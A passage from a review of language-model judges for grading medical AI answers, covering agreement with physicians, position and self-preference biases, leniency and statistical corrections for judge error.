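| Adequacy and safety in lung cancer care | Raw agreement | 0.90 |
| Mental health counselling | Raw agreement | 0.73 |
| Matches between medical terms | Raw agreement | 0.66 |
| Quality of medical images | Kappa | 0.88 |
| Level of clinical risk, in four grades | Kappa | 0.67 |
| Educators' dialogues and personalised discharge summaries | Kappa | 0.59 |
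| Safety of counselling responses | Correlation | 0.48 |

The highest agreement and the highest kappa both come from tasks that have little to do with explanations for patients. Li and colleagues note that juries are near the top for raw agreement, which they see as support for combining judges. But the jury with the best result graded multiple-choice questions, so the task may explain its score better than the number of judges.

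The same judge can agree with people much less when the test material is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. Common measures of agreement can also give different values for the same data. One study in the review reported raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

Agreement also depends on which quality of an answer is being graded. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions, each with three expert ratings. On average, the models matched the experts' typical rating 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, 70.0% on the extent of possible harm, 68.2% on whether anything was missing, and 48.6% on empathy. One model matched the experts only 13% of the time on missing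 content.

These judges were older and fairly weak, but missing content is hard to detect for any judge that has no list of required points. Such a judge must identify the INR warning as necessary before it can detect that Answer A lacks it. The NOHARM judge, which had such a list, reached a kappa of 0.80 with physicians. The list probably helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from it.

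Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five model judges with clinicians on answers to real questions from community health workers. Collaco and colleagues report that the best judge performed as well as human graders on only four of 11 criteria, and that the results also varied by language. Bokov and colleagues report that combining the judges into a jury improved agreement only slightly.

A judge can rank answers well and still give the wrong scores. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues had four clinicians check their judge on nine answers about complex HIV cases, from models instructed to be brief. On safety, the judge's ranking was close to the clinicians' (a correlation of 0.82), but its scores averaged 1.22 points higher on the six-step scale. Such a judge could help to choose the safer of two models, but if a developer applied a pass mark to its scores, it would pass answers that clinicians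 would fail. Nine answers are too few to settle how lenient the judge is, and the researchers deliberately chose good and bad answers, which makes ranking easier. GPT-5.1 erred in the other direction on ClinConsensus, where it graded more strictly than both groups of physicians.

### Why agreement among physicians can be a low bar

Researchers often call a judge good enough if it agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with one another. The MedHELM jury met this standard on answers that included clinical notes and replies to patients. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. But the sample was small, and 0.43 is itself poor agreement.

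A simple model shows how much better a grader could do. Suppose each clinician's score is the true quality of the answer plus some random error, and a single clinician's reliability is 0.43. A perfect grader, one that always knew the true quality, would have a correlation with one clinician of

√0.43 = 0.66.

(The intraclass correlation would be slightly lower, because it also reflects differences in the spread of the scores.) By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three clinicians would have a reliability of 0.69, and the perfect grader's correlation with that average would be √0.69 = 0.83. The jury's 0.47 is well below both figures, so although it matched the clinicians' agreement with one another, it was still far from grading as well as possible.

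Poor study design also makes it easier for a judge to match physicians, because they agree less with one another when the criteria are vague. In the study of prostate cancer messages by Hao and colleagues, a judge with an agreement of 0.50 would have matched the agreement among clinicians on some criteria in the first round, but on none in the last, after they had discussed and revised the criteria.

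A generous definition of agreement has a similar effect. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a jury to grade conversations in which an AI agent books appointments, requests prescriptions and advises a simulated patient. The conversations have up to 15 exchanges each and are among the longest texts any medical judge has graded. The jury applied 102 criteria and gave scores from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Its "adjacent agreement" with clinicians was 79% to 93%, which the researchers describe as equal to or better than agreement between clinicians. Adjacent agreement normally counts scores one point apart as a match, so a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would agree with every clinician who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

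Measured agreement depends just as much on which expert verdicts the judge is compared with. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. Suppose three physicians give yes-or-no verdicts and split on 40% of answers. On those answers, any verdict matches at least one physician. A coin toss would agree with at least one of them in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70% of cases, but with the majority in only 50%.

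A judge can also agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other, yet make different kinds of error. Suppose only half of all physicians look for the INR warning. Two physicians chosen at random will agree about Answer A half of the time. A judge that never checks for the warning will also agree with a random physician half of the time, so it appears just as good. But a panel of several physicians will probably include someone who notices the omission, whereas the judge will pass every answer that lacks the warning, whichever model wrote it.

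A fairer test compares the judge and each physician against the same reference. Researchers can leave out one physician, take the majority verdict of the others as the reference, and count how often the judge and the left-out physician each match it. They repeat this for every physician on the panel. For safety warnings, they should also report results separately for answers that the majority considers incomplete, because a judge that is too lenient about omissions can still do well on the other answers.

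## Systematic errors of language models as graders

A judge's mistakes do the most damage when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong. If it wrongly marks criteria "met" as often as it wrongly marks them "not met", the mistakes cancel out, and a model's average over thousands of criteria will be about right. If every mistake is a wrong "met", the average will be ten percentage points too high, however many answers the judge grades.

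*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbots 85% of the time, but that model judges could favour long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, however, found no preference for long answers. Medical studies have since measured the biases related to position and to judges' own answers, and have found several others.

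### Replacing the experts in a German hospital

In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues published the most detailed medical test so far. They had six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, grade four sets of texts using three grading formats. Clinicians at a German university hospital had already graded the same texts.

| Texts | Format | Expert grading |
|---|---|---|
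| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores from 1 to 5 | 2,695 ratings |
| Summaries of nursing notes | Mostly scores from 1 to 5 | 3,990 ratings |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Choice of the better text | 700 ratings |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Search for serious errors | Two oncologists |

The researchers then picked one well-performing judge for each format and asked what would change if it replaced the experts. For scores, they chose GPT-OSS-120B with worked examples in its prompt. It gave a different score from the experts in 57.2% of cases. Clinicians also differ from one another on a five-point scale, so this disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Most judges had an average error no larger than the clinicians' own on the nursing summaries, but all of them did worse than the clinicians on the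 report summaries.

The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. On the report summaries, GPT-OSS-120B scored conciseness 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 points too high, but thoroughness 0.48 points too low. A hospital could not correct the scores on each criterion by a fixed amount, because the bias sometimes differed between types of text. For example, the model scored usefulness too high on the report summaries and too low on the nursing summaries.

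In the paired comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the experts' verdict in 41.7% of cases, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%). Ties could account for about 8 percentage points of this disagreement, since the experts declared some ties and the model declared none. Even so, no model judge came close overall to the 91% accuracy that the researchers used as the human standard for this format.

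Qwen3-235B with detailed rules was the best judge for finding errors in the letters to cancer patients. It missed 10.2% of the sections in which at least one oncologist had found a serious error. It also raised many false alarms. The confidence interval suggests that about 88 of the 710 sections contained a serious error. If so, the judge's AC1 of 0.52 implies roughly 200 false alarms, more than two for every real error it caught. MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, missed 87% of the errors with the same rules.

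A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering caught 62% of the serious errors, while the ordinary version caught 90% with the same prompt. A larger share of the reasoning version's flags were correct, so reasoning seems to have made it less likely to flag an answer. Having fewer false flags doesn't make up for missing more errors when a missed error can harm a patient.

These results do not transfer directly to a question like the one about ibuprofen. The texts were hospital documents in German, not answers to patients' questions, and the study included no closed frontier model. Each format also used different texts, so the study cannot show whether judges find paired comparison harder than scoring or whether the discharge summaries were harder to judge.

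### The order of the answers

If a judge tends to pick the first of two texts, its choice between Answer A and a longer version will depend on which comes first.

Pakull and colleagues showed the judges every pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Depending on the judge, 17% to 34% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. MedGemma 27B agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the clinician's summary came first and 30% when it came second. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement fell from 50% to 48%. The study does not establish why judges favour the first text.

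Researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the answers, so that a judge's habit of picking the first text can't decide the result, whatever causes the habit. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, and two different winners as a tie. Swapping doubles the number of model calls and produces fewer clear results. Under this rule, about a third of MedGemma's comparisons would have ended in ties. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for a particular style, because a judge can apply that preference in either order.

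### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that gives its own answers high scores may simply have written good answers. Researchers usually compare its scores with those that other graders give the same answers.

Philipp and colleagues compared language models with physicians as graders of answers to the German medical flashcards in their benchmark, MedQADE. Nine models graded the answers, including the five that had answered the 3,800 cards. All ten physicians graded a core set of 200 cards. Their mean pairwise kappa was 0.61, and a single physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians. The other eight models ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

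The best judge therefore did about as well as an individual physician, but under easy conditions. Each answer was a word or a short term, and the judge had a reference answer. It did not have to assess several claims or detect a missing warning, such as the one about the INR.

Four of the five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points lower. In five of six comparisons, a model also rated answers from another model in its family 4 to 12 points higher than judges from outside the family did.

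These figures may mix self-preference with general leniency. A judge that gives high scores to all answers will also give high scores to its own, and the comparison with outside judges does not separate the two effects.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tried to separate self-preference from general leniency. He removed the second half of the last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models respond. The same four models then judged whether each response dealt appropriately with the missing information, for example by asking a question instead of giving a confident answer. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them. But GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more lenient than the other judges towards the other models' responses. Subtracting this leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap as possible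 self-preference.

For GPT-5.5 alone, this remainder could still be due to chance. Across all four models, the link between judge and provider was stronger with the actual pairing of judges and models than with any of the other 23 possible pairings. This gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest this test can produce with four models.

Rubrics do not prevent self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models, so rates of 15% and 10% would give a ratio of 1.5. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54. By this measure, six of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own answers than with others', and four were clearly stricter. The bias shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five models,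 not physicians, determined the correct verdicts in this part of the study, so the figures measure how far a judge departs from other judges.

Self-preference persisted when the researchers used criteria that a computer can check, such as an instruction to avoid commas. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook its own failure as one by an unrelated model. That ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall. But the result shows that unclear wording in the criteria cannot be the only cause of self-preference.

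In medicine, the bias was stronger for criteria that subtract points for mistakes than for criteria that add points. It was also stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. A model that told the woman to stop taking warfarin would therefore be an especially poor choice to check its own answer for that mistake.

Models probably favour their own answers partly because they recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own output, as earlier research had suggested. It was also much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they graded one at a time, perhaps because the contrast makes a familiar style easier to spot. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* hypothesises the same explanation for a gap between GPT-4o's ratings and those of four medical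 professionals.

Language models do not always favor their own answers. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o graded answers about blood vessel surgery, including their own. Each ranked the other's answers above its own and scored its own answers lower than the other model did. The study had no human graders, so it cannot show which scores were right.

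The obvious remedy for self-preference is to choose judges from model families that are not in the test. Excluding only the tested model is not enough, because other models in its family may favour it too. Combining judges from several families is less effective. When Pombal and colleagues combined one judge from each of five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

Researchers who have already used a judge related to a model under test can remove it and see whether the results change. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 conversations in which patients pressed a model for treatment they did not need. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients, was one of the models under test and was also one of the three judges. Without its vote, 99.4% of the verdicts stayed the same.

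### Favouring text by any language model

Choosing a judge from another model family will not help if judges prefer the way language models write in general. The Mayo Clinic study by Hao and colleagues, which used models from 2024, gives an early sign of this preference. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 graded replies to patients written by a GPT-4-based bot and by the clinic's staff. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 favoured its own drafts and the other judges also preferred the bot's replies, whereas clinicians preferred them only for empathy.

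The published averages partly contradict this account. They show GPT-4 giving the bot 17.7 out of 20 and the staff 19.45, which would mean it preferred the staff. The figures could be misprinted, but the discrepancy makes the paper weak evidence that GPT-4 favoured itself.

Of the other three judges, GPT-4o rated GPT-4's drafts 1.87 points higher than the staff's replies, Gemini 1.91 and Llama 1.93. Gemini and Llama come from different companies than GPT-4 but showed as large a gap as GPT-4o, so a shared bias towards machine-written text explains the results better than self-preference.

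Pakull and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about discharge summaries. Clinicians chose the model's summary over the human one in 7.4% of comparisons, while GPT-OSS-120B chose it in 33.7%. But part of this gap would arise even if the judge had no preference for model-written summaries, because a judge that sometimes guesses will pick the less popular summary more often than clinicians do.

The researchers' main evidence is which way verdicts changed when they swapped the summaries. MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of cases and to the clinician's in 2%. They also note that some judges switched to the model's text more often than Qwen3-235B, which had written it, so self-recognition was not the main cause. They suggest that judges favour wording typical of language models.

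However, a judge biased towards whichever text comes first could produce the same reversals. If the clinician's summary starts in first place, swapping puts the model's summary there, and such a judge will switch to it. The figures for another judge, Magistral, fit this explanation. Its verdicts moved towards the model's text in 24% of cases and away from it in 5%, a net shift of 19 points, and its accuracy fell by the same amount when the clinician's summary moved to second place.

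After averaging the two orders to remove the effect of position, MedGemma and Magistral agreed with the experts about 42% of the time. Random guessing would give about 46%, allowing for the experts' ties. These two judges may have slightly preferred machine-written text, but with 35 pairs of summaries the difference could easily be chance.

None of these studies tested a remedy. Until one does, a language model is a poor choice of judge for comparing a chatbot with clinicians, because any bias toward machine-written text would make the chatbot look better than it is.

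### Leniency

In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians and the author, also a physician, graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The stricter of the two clinicians accepted 52% and the other 70%. The table shows how often each judge accepted a response and its kappa with each clinician. The last two rows combine the four judges.

| Judge or rule | Accepted | Kappa, stricter clinician | Kappa, more lenient clinician |
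|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two judges accept | 82% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All four judges accept | 62% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, by margins too large to be explained by chance. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so how lenient the judges look depends a good deal on which clinician is treated as correct.

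The way Afrasyab shortened the messages could also have affected the result. Of the 33 prompts behind the 50 responses, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered safely. But the gap between the judges and the human majority was larger for the 28 responses to clinical questions that did lack important information. Flawed prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the leniency, although Afrasyab alone decided which prompts were sound.

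Pooling the judges' decisions did not in itself improve agreement. Accepting a response when at least two judges accepted it was little better than using GPT-5.5 alone. Requiring all four to accept it gave the highest kappa with the stricter clinician, but this was only slightly higher than Grok's kappa alone.

This unanimity rule probably works because it is strict. In the table, kappa with the stricter clinician rises almost steadily as the share of accepted responses falls. With the more lenient clinician, unanimity did worse than three of the four single judges. Unanimity may suit safety checks, where a false "safe" is the worse mistake, but it does not make the judges better at recognising a safe response. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four judges accepted. The comparison is exploratory, and its confidence intervals are wide and overlapping.

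GPT-5.1 was stricter than both groups of physicians on ClinConsensus, so not every judge is lenient. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's leniency against physicians on the criteria being graded, and cannot assume that a unanimity rule will correct it.

### Judges that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues told physicians and model judges to abstain from grading an answer when they lacked the expertise for a confident verdict. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, including the two that agreed best with the physicians, which never abstained.

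The judges rarely abstain, which is a problem because even the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed with the physicians' majority on 12% of the answers in the core set. It gave these verdicts as definitely as the rest, so a clinic would not know which ones to send to a physician.

The two smallest judges abstained more often, on 4% and 6% of answers, but not clearly more on hard questions than on easy ones, so their abstentions would be a poor guide to where they needed help. The study did not test whether any judge abstained on the answers it would otherwise have misgraded. The physicians also varied widely, and they often disagreed about which questions were hard.

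Disagreement between judges might substitute for abstention. In Afrasyab's sample, the four judges split on 13 of the 50 responses. The stricter clinician accepted only three of those 13, compared with 74% of the responses that all four judges accepted. Sending the split cases to a physician would have focused attention on doubtful responses, but it would have missed the eight that all four judges accepted and the stricter clinician did not.

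### Prompts and criteria

Changing the wording of the grading prompt can change the scores of the same texts. Pakull and colleagues tested a plain prompt with the criteria as shown to the experts, a longer prompt with the rules used to train the experts, and a prompt with worked examples. The rules increased the average scoring error of every model, by up to about 0.25 points on the five-point scale, although the researchers had expected them to help.

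One suggested explanation is that a model learns a working meaning for words such as "thorough" during training, which a written rule replaces and examples refine. The study did not test this explanation, and examples were not always better. Examples improved every judge's accuracy in paired comparisons, by up to 14 points. In the search for serious errors, they raised the share that Qwen3-Next-80B caught by 17 points but lowered the share that Qwen3-235B caught by 15. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats.

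The same prompt can also produce different verdicts from one run to the next. Across three runs, the average rate of disagreement on whether a section contained a serious error was 6.5% to 10.3%, depending on the judge. A small difference between prompts in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Combining judges did not solve these problems. A majority vote of three models brought no measurable gain on the German hospital texts. Philipp and colleagues tried combinations of three, five or seven judges on their flashcards. The best combination had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose the combination on the same cards they used to test it.

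Judges can also apply the same rubric differently. Dinc and Ardic gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o identical criteria, but the two models' scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.15. They disagreed most about Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had answered the wrong case 15 times. Claude gave credit for good reasoning in those answers, while GPT-4o gave them almost no points. In total, Claude gave Gemini 431 of 480 points, and GPT-4o gave it 273. A rule in the rubric for grading answers about the wrong patient might have removed much of this gap.

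The evidence for narrower criteria is stronger than for most other remedies. In the study by Peng and colleagues, two physicians graded 95 of the simulated conversations. The jury's kappa with the physicians was 0.96 and 0.94 on whether the model had agreed to provide the unneeded scan or drug, but 0.87 and 0.77 on whether it had refused appropriately. The jury was also more lenient on the second question, grading 56% of the conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 50% and 44% for the physicians.

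The same jury never found that the model had avoided the patient's request, although the physicians found this in 5% and 11% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that verdict in 7% of conversations, but the other two judges outvoted it every time. A majority vote can therefore miss a rare problem that one judge detects.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, found an even larger difference between criteria. They tested judges on 64 responses to messages written in the voice of people with psychosis, choosing judges that had written none of the responses. The best judge matched the human verdicts perfectly (kappa 1.00) on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. The jury's kappa was only 0.34 on whether a response encouraged or expanded on the person's delusion. The human graders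 had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the perfect agreement shows that the criterion was clear but doesn't establish that the judge had clinical skill.

A judge that scores several qualities separately may still base every score on its overall impression of the answer. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a panel of judges to rate summaries on four qualities. The judges' scores for one quality correlated at 0.87 with the experts' scores for that quality and at 0.85 with the experts' scores for the others, so the panel had in effect measured the overall quality of each summary four times. An overall impression is less likely to affect a criterion such as "says that regular paracetamol can raise the INR", because the judge has to find a particular statement.

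Pombal and colleagues found that judges related to the model they grade showed slightly more self-preference when they graded such criteria one at a time than when they saw the whole rubric. This may be because a judge can more easily explain away a single failure in its own answer.

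## What grading errors do to model comparisons and to claims about patients

If researchers know how often a model judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, they can estimate the score that physicians would have given. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the calculation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

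### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Sensitivity here is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The accepted answers are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

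The Mayo Clinic judge that Collaco and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 0.946 and a specificity of 0.902. If it accepted 80% of a new set of answers, the estimated share that the physicians would have accepted would be (0.80 + 0.902 − 1) / (0.946 + 0.902 − 1) = 0.702 / 0.848 = 82.8%. This estimate would include any mistakes the physicians would have made.

The raw score is too low in this example because most of the answers are good, so the judge has many chances to reject a good one. When most answers are bad, the raw score is too high. If only 30% were good, this judge would accept 35%. Its raw scores are about right when 64% of answers are good, and it makes models below that level look better than they are and models above it look worse. A true gap of ten points between two models would appear as 8.5.

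The correction also adds uncertainty. If the judge graded 1,000 independent answers, the raw 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The corrected 82.8% would have a margin of 3.3 points, because the judge's error rates are also estimates, based on 1,285 interactions graded by physicians. If physicians had graded only 100 interactions, the margin would be about 6.3 points.

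A poor judge makes this much worse. The invented judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.50, so the denominator is 0.44. Dividing by 0.44 more than doubles any sampling error in the observed rate. When the denominator is close to zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers about equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

### When the error rates don't carry over

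The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the answers used to measure those rates. The Mayo Clinic rates come from questions about surgery, with approved guidance at hand, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for questions about warfarin.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model judge can be stricter than physicians on one task and more lenient on another. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71%, compared with 88% from physicians. On real emergency cases, it gave 82%, compared with their 78%. A correction based on the journal cases would raise the model's emergency scores, which were already higher than the physicians'.

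A judge's specificity also depends on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. If a judge rejects 95% of answers that contain a false claim but only 60% of those that omit a warning, its specificity is 0.88 for a model whose bad answers are four-fifths false claims and one-fifth omitted warnings, and 0.67 for a model with the opposite mix. The second model gains an advantage because more of its bad answers are accepted, even though the judge applies the same standard to both models. Length could have a similar effect if a judge finds a false sentence more easily in a short answer than in a long one.

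### How the worse model can come first

Suppose Model A gives a good answer 70% of the time and Model B 74%. Suppose also that the judge is a model from the same family as A, and passes a larger share of A's bad answers than of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True share of good answers | 70% | 74% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Good answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 66.5% | 70.3% |
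| Bad answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| **Observed score** | **74.0%** | **72.9%** |

A appears to be better. Grading more answers would not help, because the observed scores would only settle more firmly on 74.0% and 72.9%.

Correcting both scores with the judge's average specificity, 0.825, gives 72.9% for A and 71.5% for B, which widens A's false lead from 1.1 points to 1.4. Correcting each score with the judge's specificity for that model restores the true scores, 70% and 74%.

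The example assumes a strong bias, in which the judge accepts A's bad answers 2.5 times as often as B's. Pombal and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.54 for GPT-5 on HealthBench. At that ratio, B's lead would shrink from 4 points to 1.8. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four clinical tasks, so the size of the bias has to be measured each time.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case outside medicine in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, for which the right answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two model judges' grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting those grades with the same error rates for both models widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. All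 four confidence intervals excluded zero. The reversal occurred because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Self-preference cannot explain it, since one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, belonged to the same family as the model that lost out.

The choice of judge can also reverse a medical finding. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several models judge answers to simulated mental health patients. OLMo's grades showed a chatbot recommending medical services more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while Qwen's grades of the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. The judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their average kappa with one another was only 0.118, so better judges would probably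 conflict less. But a significance test accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, so it cannot detect a judge that consistently errs in one direction.

### Combining a few physician verdicts with many judge verdicts

Researchers can estimate a judge's error rates on each model's answers by having physicians grade a random sample of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to be random because the questions that judges disagree on most, which Warner and colleagues used to choose their judges, would greatly overstate a judge's usual error rate.

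If physicians grade 200 of Model A's answers, they should find about 60 bad ones. If the specificity estimated from those 60 is 0.75, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.86.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It measures the judge's average error on the physician-graded sample and subtracts that from the judge's average score on all the other answers:

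estimate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − physician's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 74% of 10,000 answers from Model A. Physicians also graded 200 of these answers and accepted 140, while the judge accepted 148 of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is therefore 8/200, or 4 percentage points, higher than the physicians', so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 74 − 4 = 70%.

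A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets. It starts from the physicians' average and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. With a fraction of 1, this is the original method. With a useless judge, the best fraction is close to 0, and the estimate falls back on the physicians alone. In the example, the best fraction is about 0.75. The margins for Model A are as follows:

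| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---:|
| 200 physician verdicts alone | ±6.4 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Prediction-powered inference also suits rubrics better, because a rubric score is a number rather than a yes or no. Researchers can subtract the physicians' score for a case from the judge's score for the same case without estimating error rates for every criterion.

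Lee and colleagues show that the older correction still works when the physician-graded sample contains a different share of good answers from the full set, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. So one physician-graded sample could, in principle, serve several models with the older correction. But researchers need physician verdicts on each model to check that the error rates are the same, which cancels much of the reduction in grading. In Fiedler's biology test, the older correction with separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

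Even the better method takes a lot of physician time to distinguish models with similar scores. With 200 graded answers per model, the estimated gap between A and B would be 4 points with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so A could still be ahead. Reducing the margin of error to below 4 points would take around 450 graded answers per model.

Researchers can also use physician verdicts to train the judge. Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run itself, using 2 to 46 physician-graded cases per task. On one task with a demanding 19-point rubric, training on 93 graded responses to two cases raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% agreement among physicians. Putting the same kind of examples in the prompt did not help consistently and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron also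 reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. A trained judge still makes errors, and it learns the leniency of the physicians who trained it. Researchers would need a separate set of graded answers to correct its scores.

### Why criteria from one case belong together

HealthBench has nearly ten times as many criteria as conversations. If a model misreads a patient's question, it may fail most of the criteria for that conversation. Ten verdicts on one answer therefore give less information about the model than ten verdicts on ten different answers.

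For groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the factor by which this increases the variance:

1 + (criteria per case − 1) × correlation between criteria of the same case

Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases with 10 criteria each, and a model meets 70% of the criteria. If all 1,000 verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 2.8 points. If verdicts on the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the margin is 5.5 points and the 1,000 verdicts give as much precision as about 270 independent ones.

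*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error when questions come in groups of any size, and applies it to reading tests in which several questions share a passage. On one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

With a rubric, the simplest remedy is to calculate one score per case and base the interval on how much those scores vary. Another is the cluster bootstrap, available in the software library from *evalci* (2026). It draws cases at random, with repeats allowed, keeps each case's criteria together and recalculates the average. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from thousands of rounds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, adds the judge's errors to this procedure. In each of 10,000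 rounds, it also draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applies the correction, so the interval covers both kinds of uncertainty. The method still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same throughout.

Test cases can also be related to each other. InclusionMed's 4,200 responses per model come from 525 HealthBench Professional conversations. In an extreme example, a test of consumer health chatbots reported that 51.6% of emergencies received advice that was not urgent enough. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces this figure to 33 of 64 answers about four patient descriptions, each in 16 variants. The descriptions cover two illnesses, severe asthma and a complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. If the 64 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points,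 but two illnesses are too few to estimate a percentage for emergencies in general.

With so few groups, even the adjusted formulas are unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals. Many medical benchmarks are this small, including NOHARM, which has 100 base cases.

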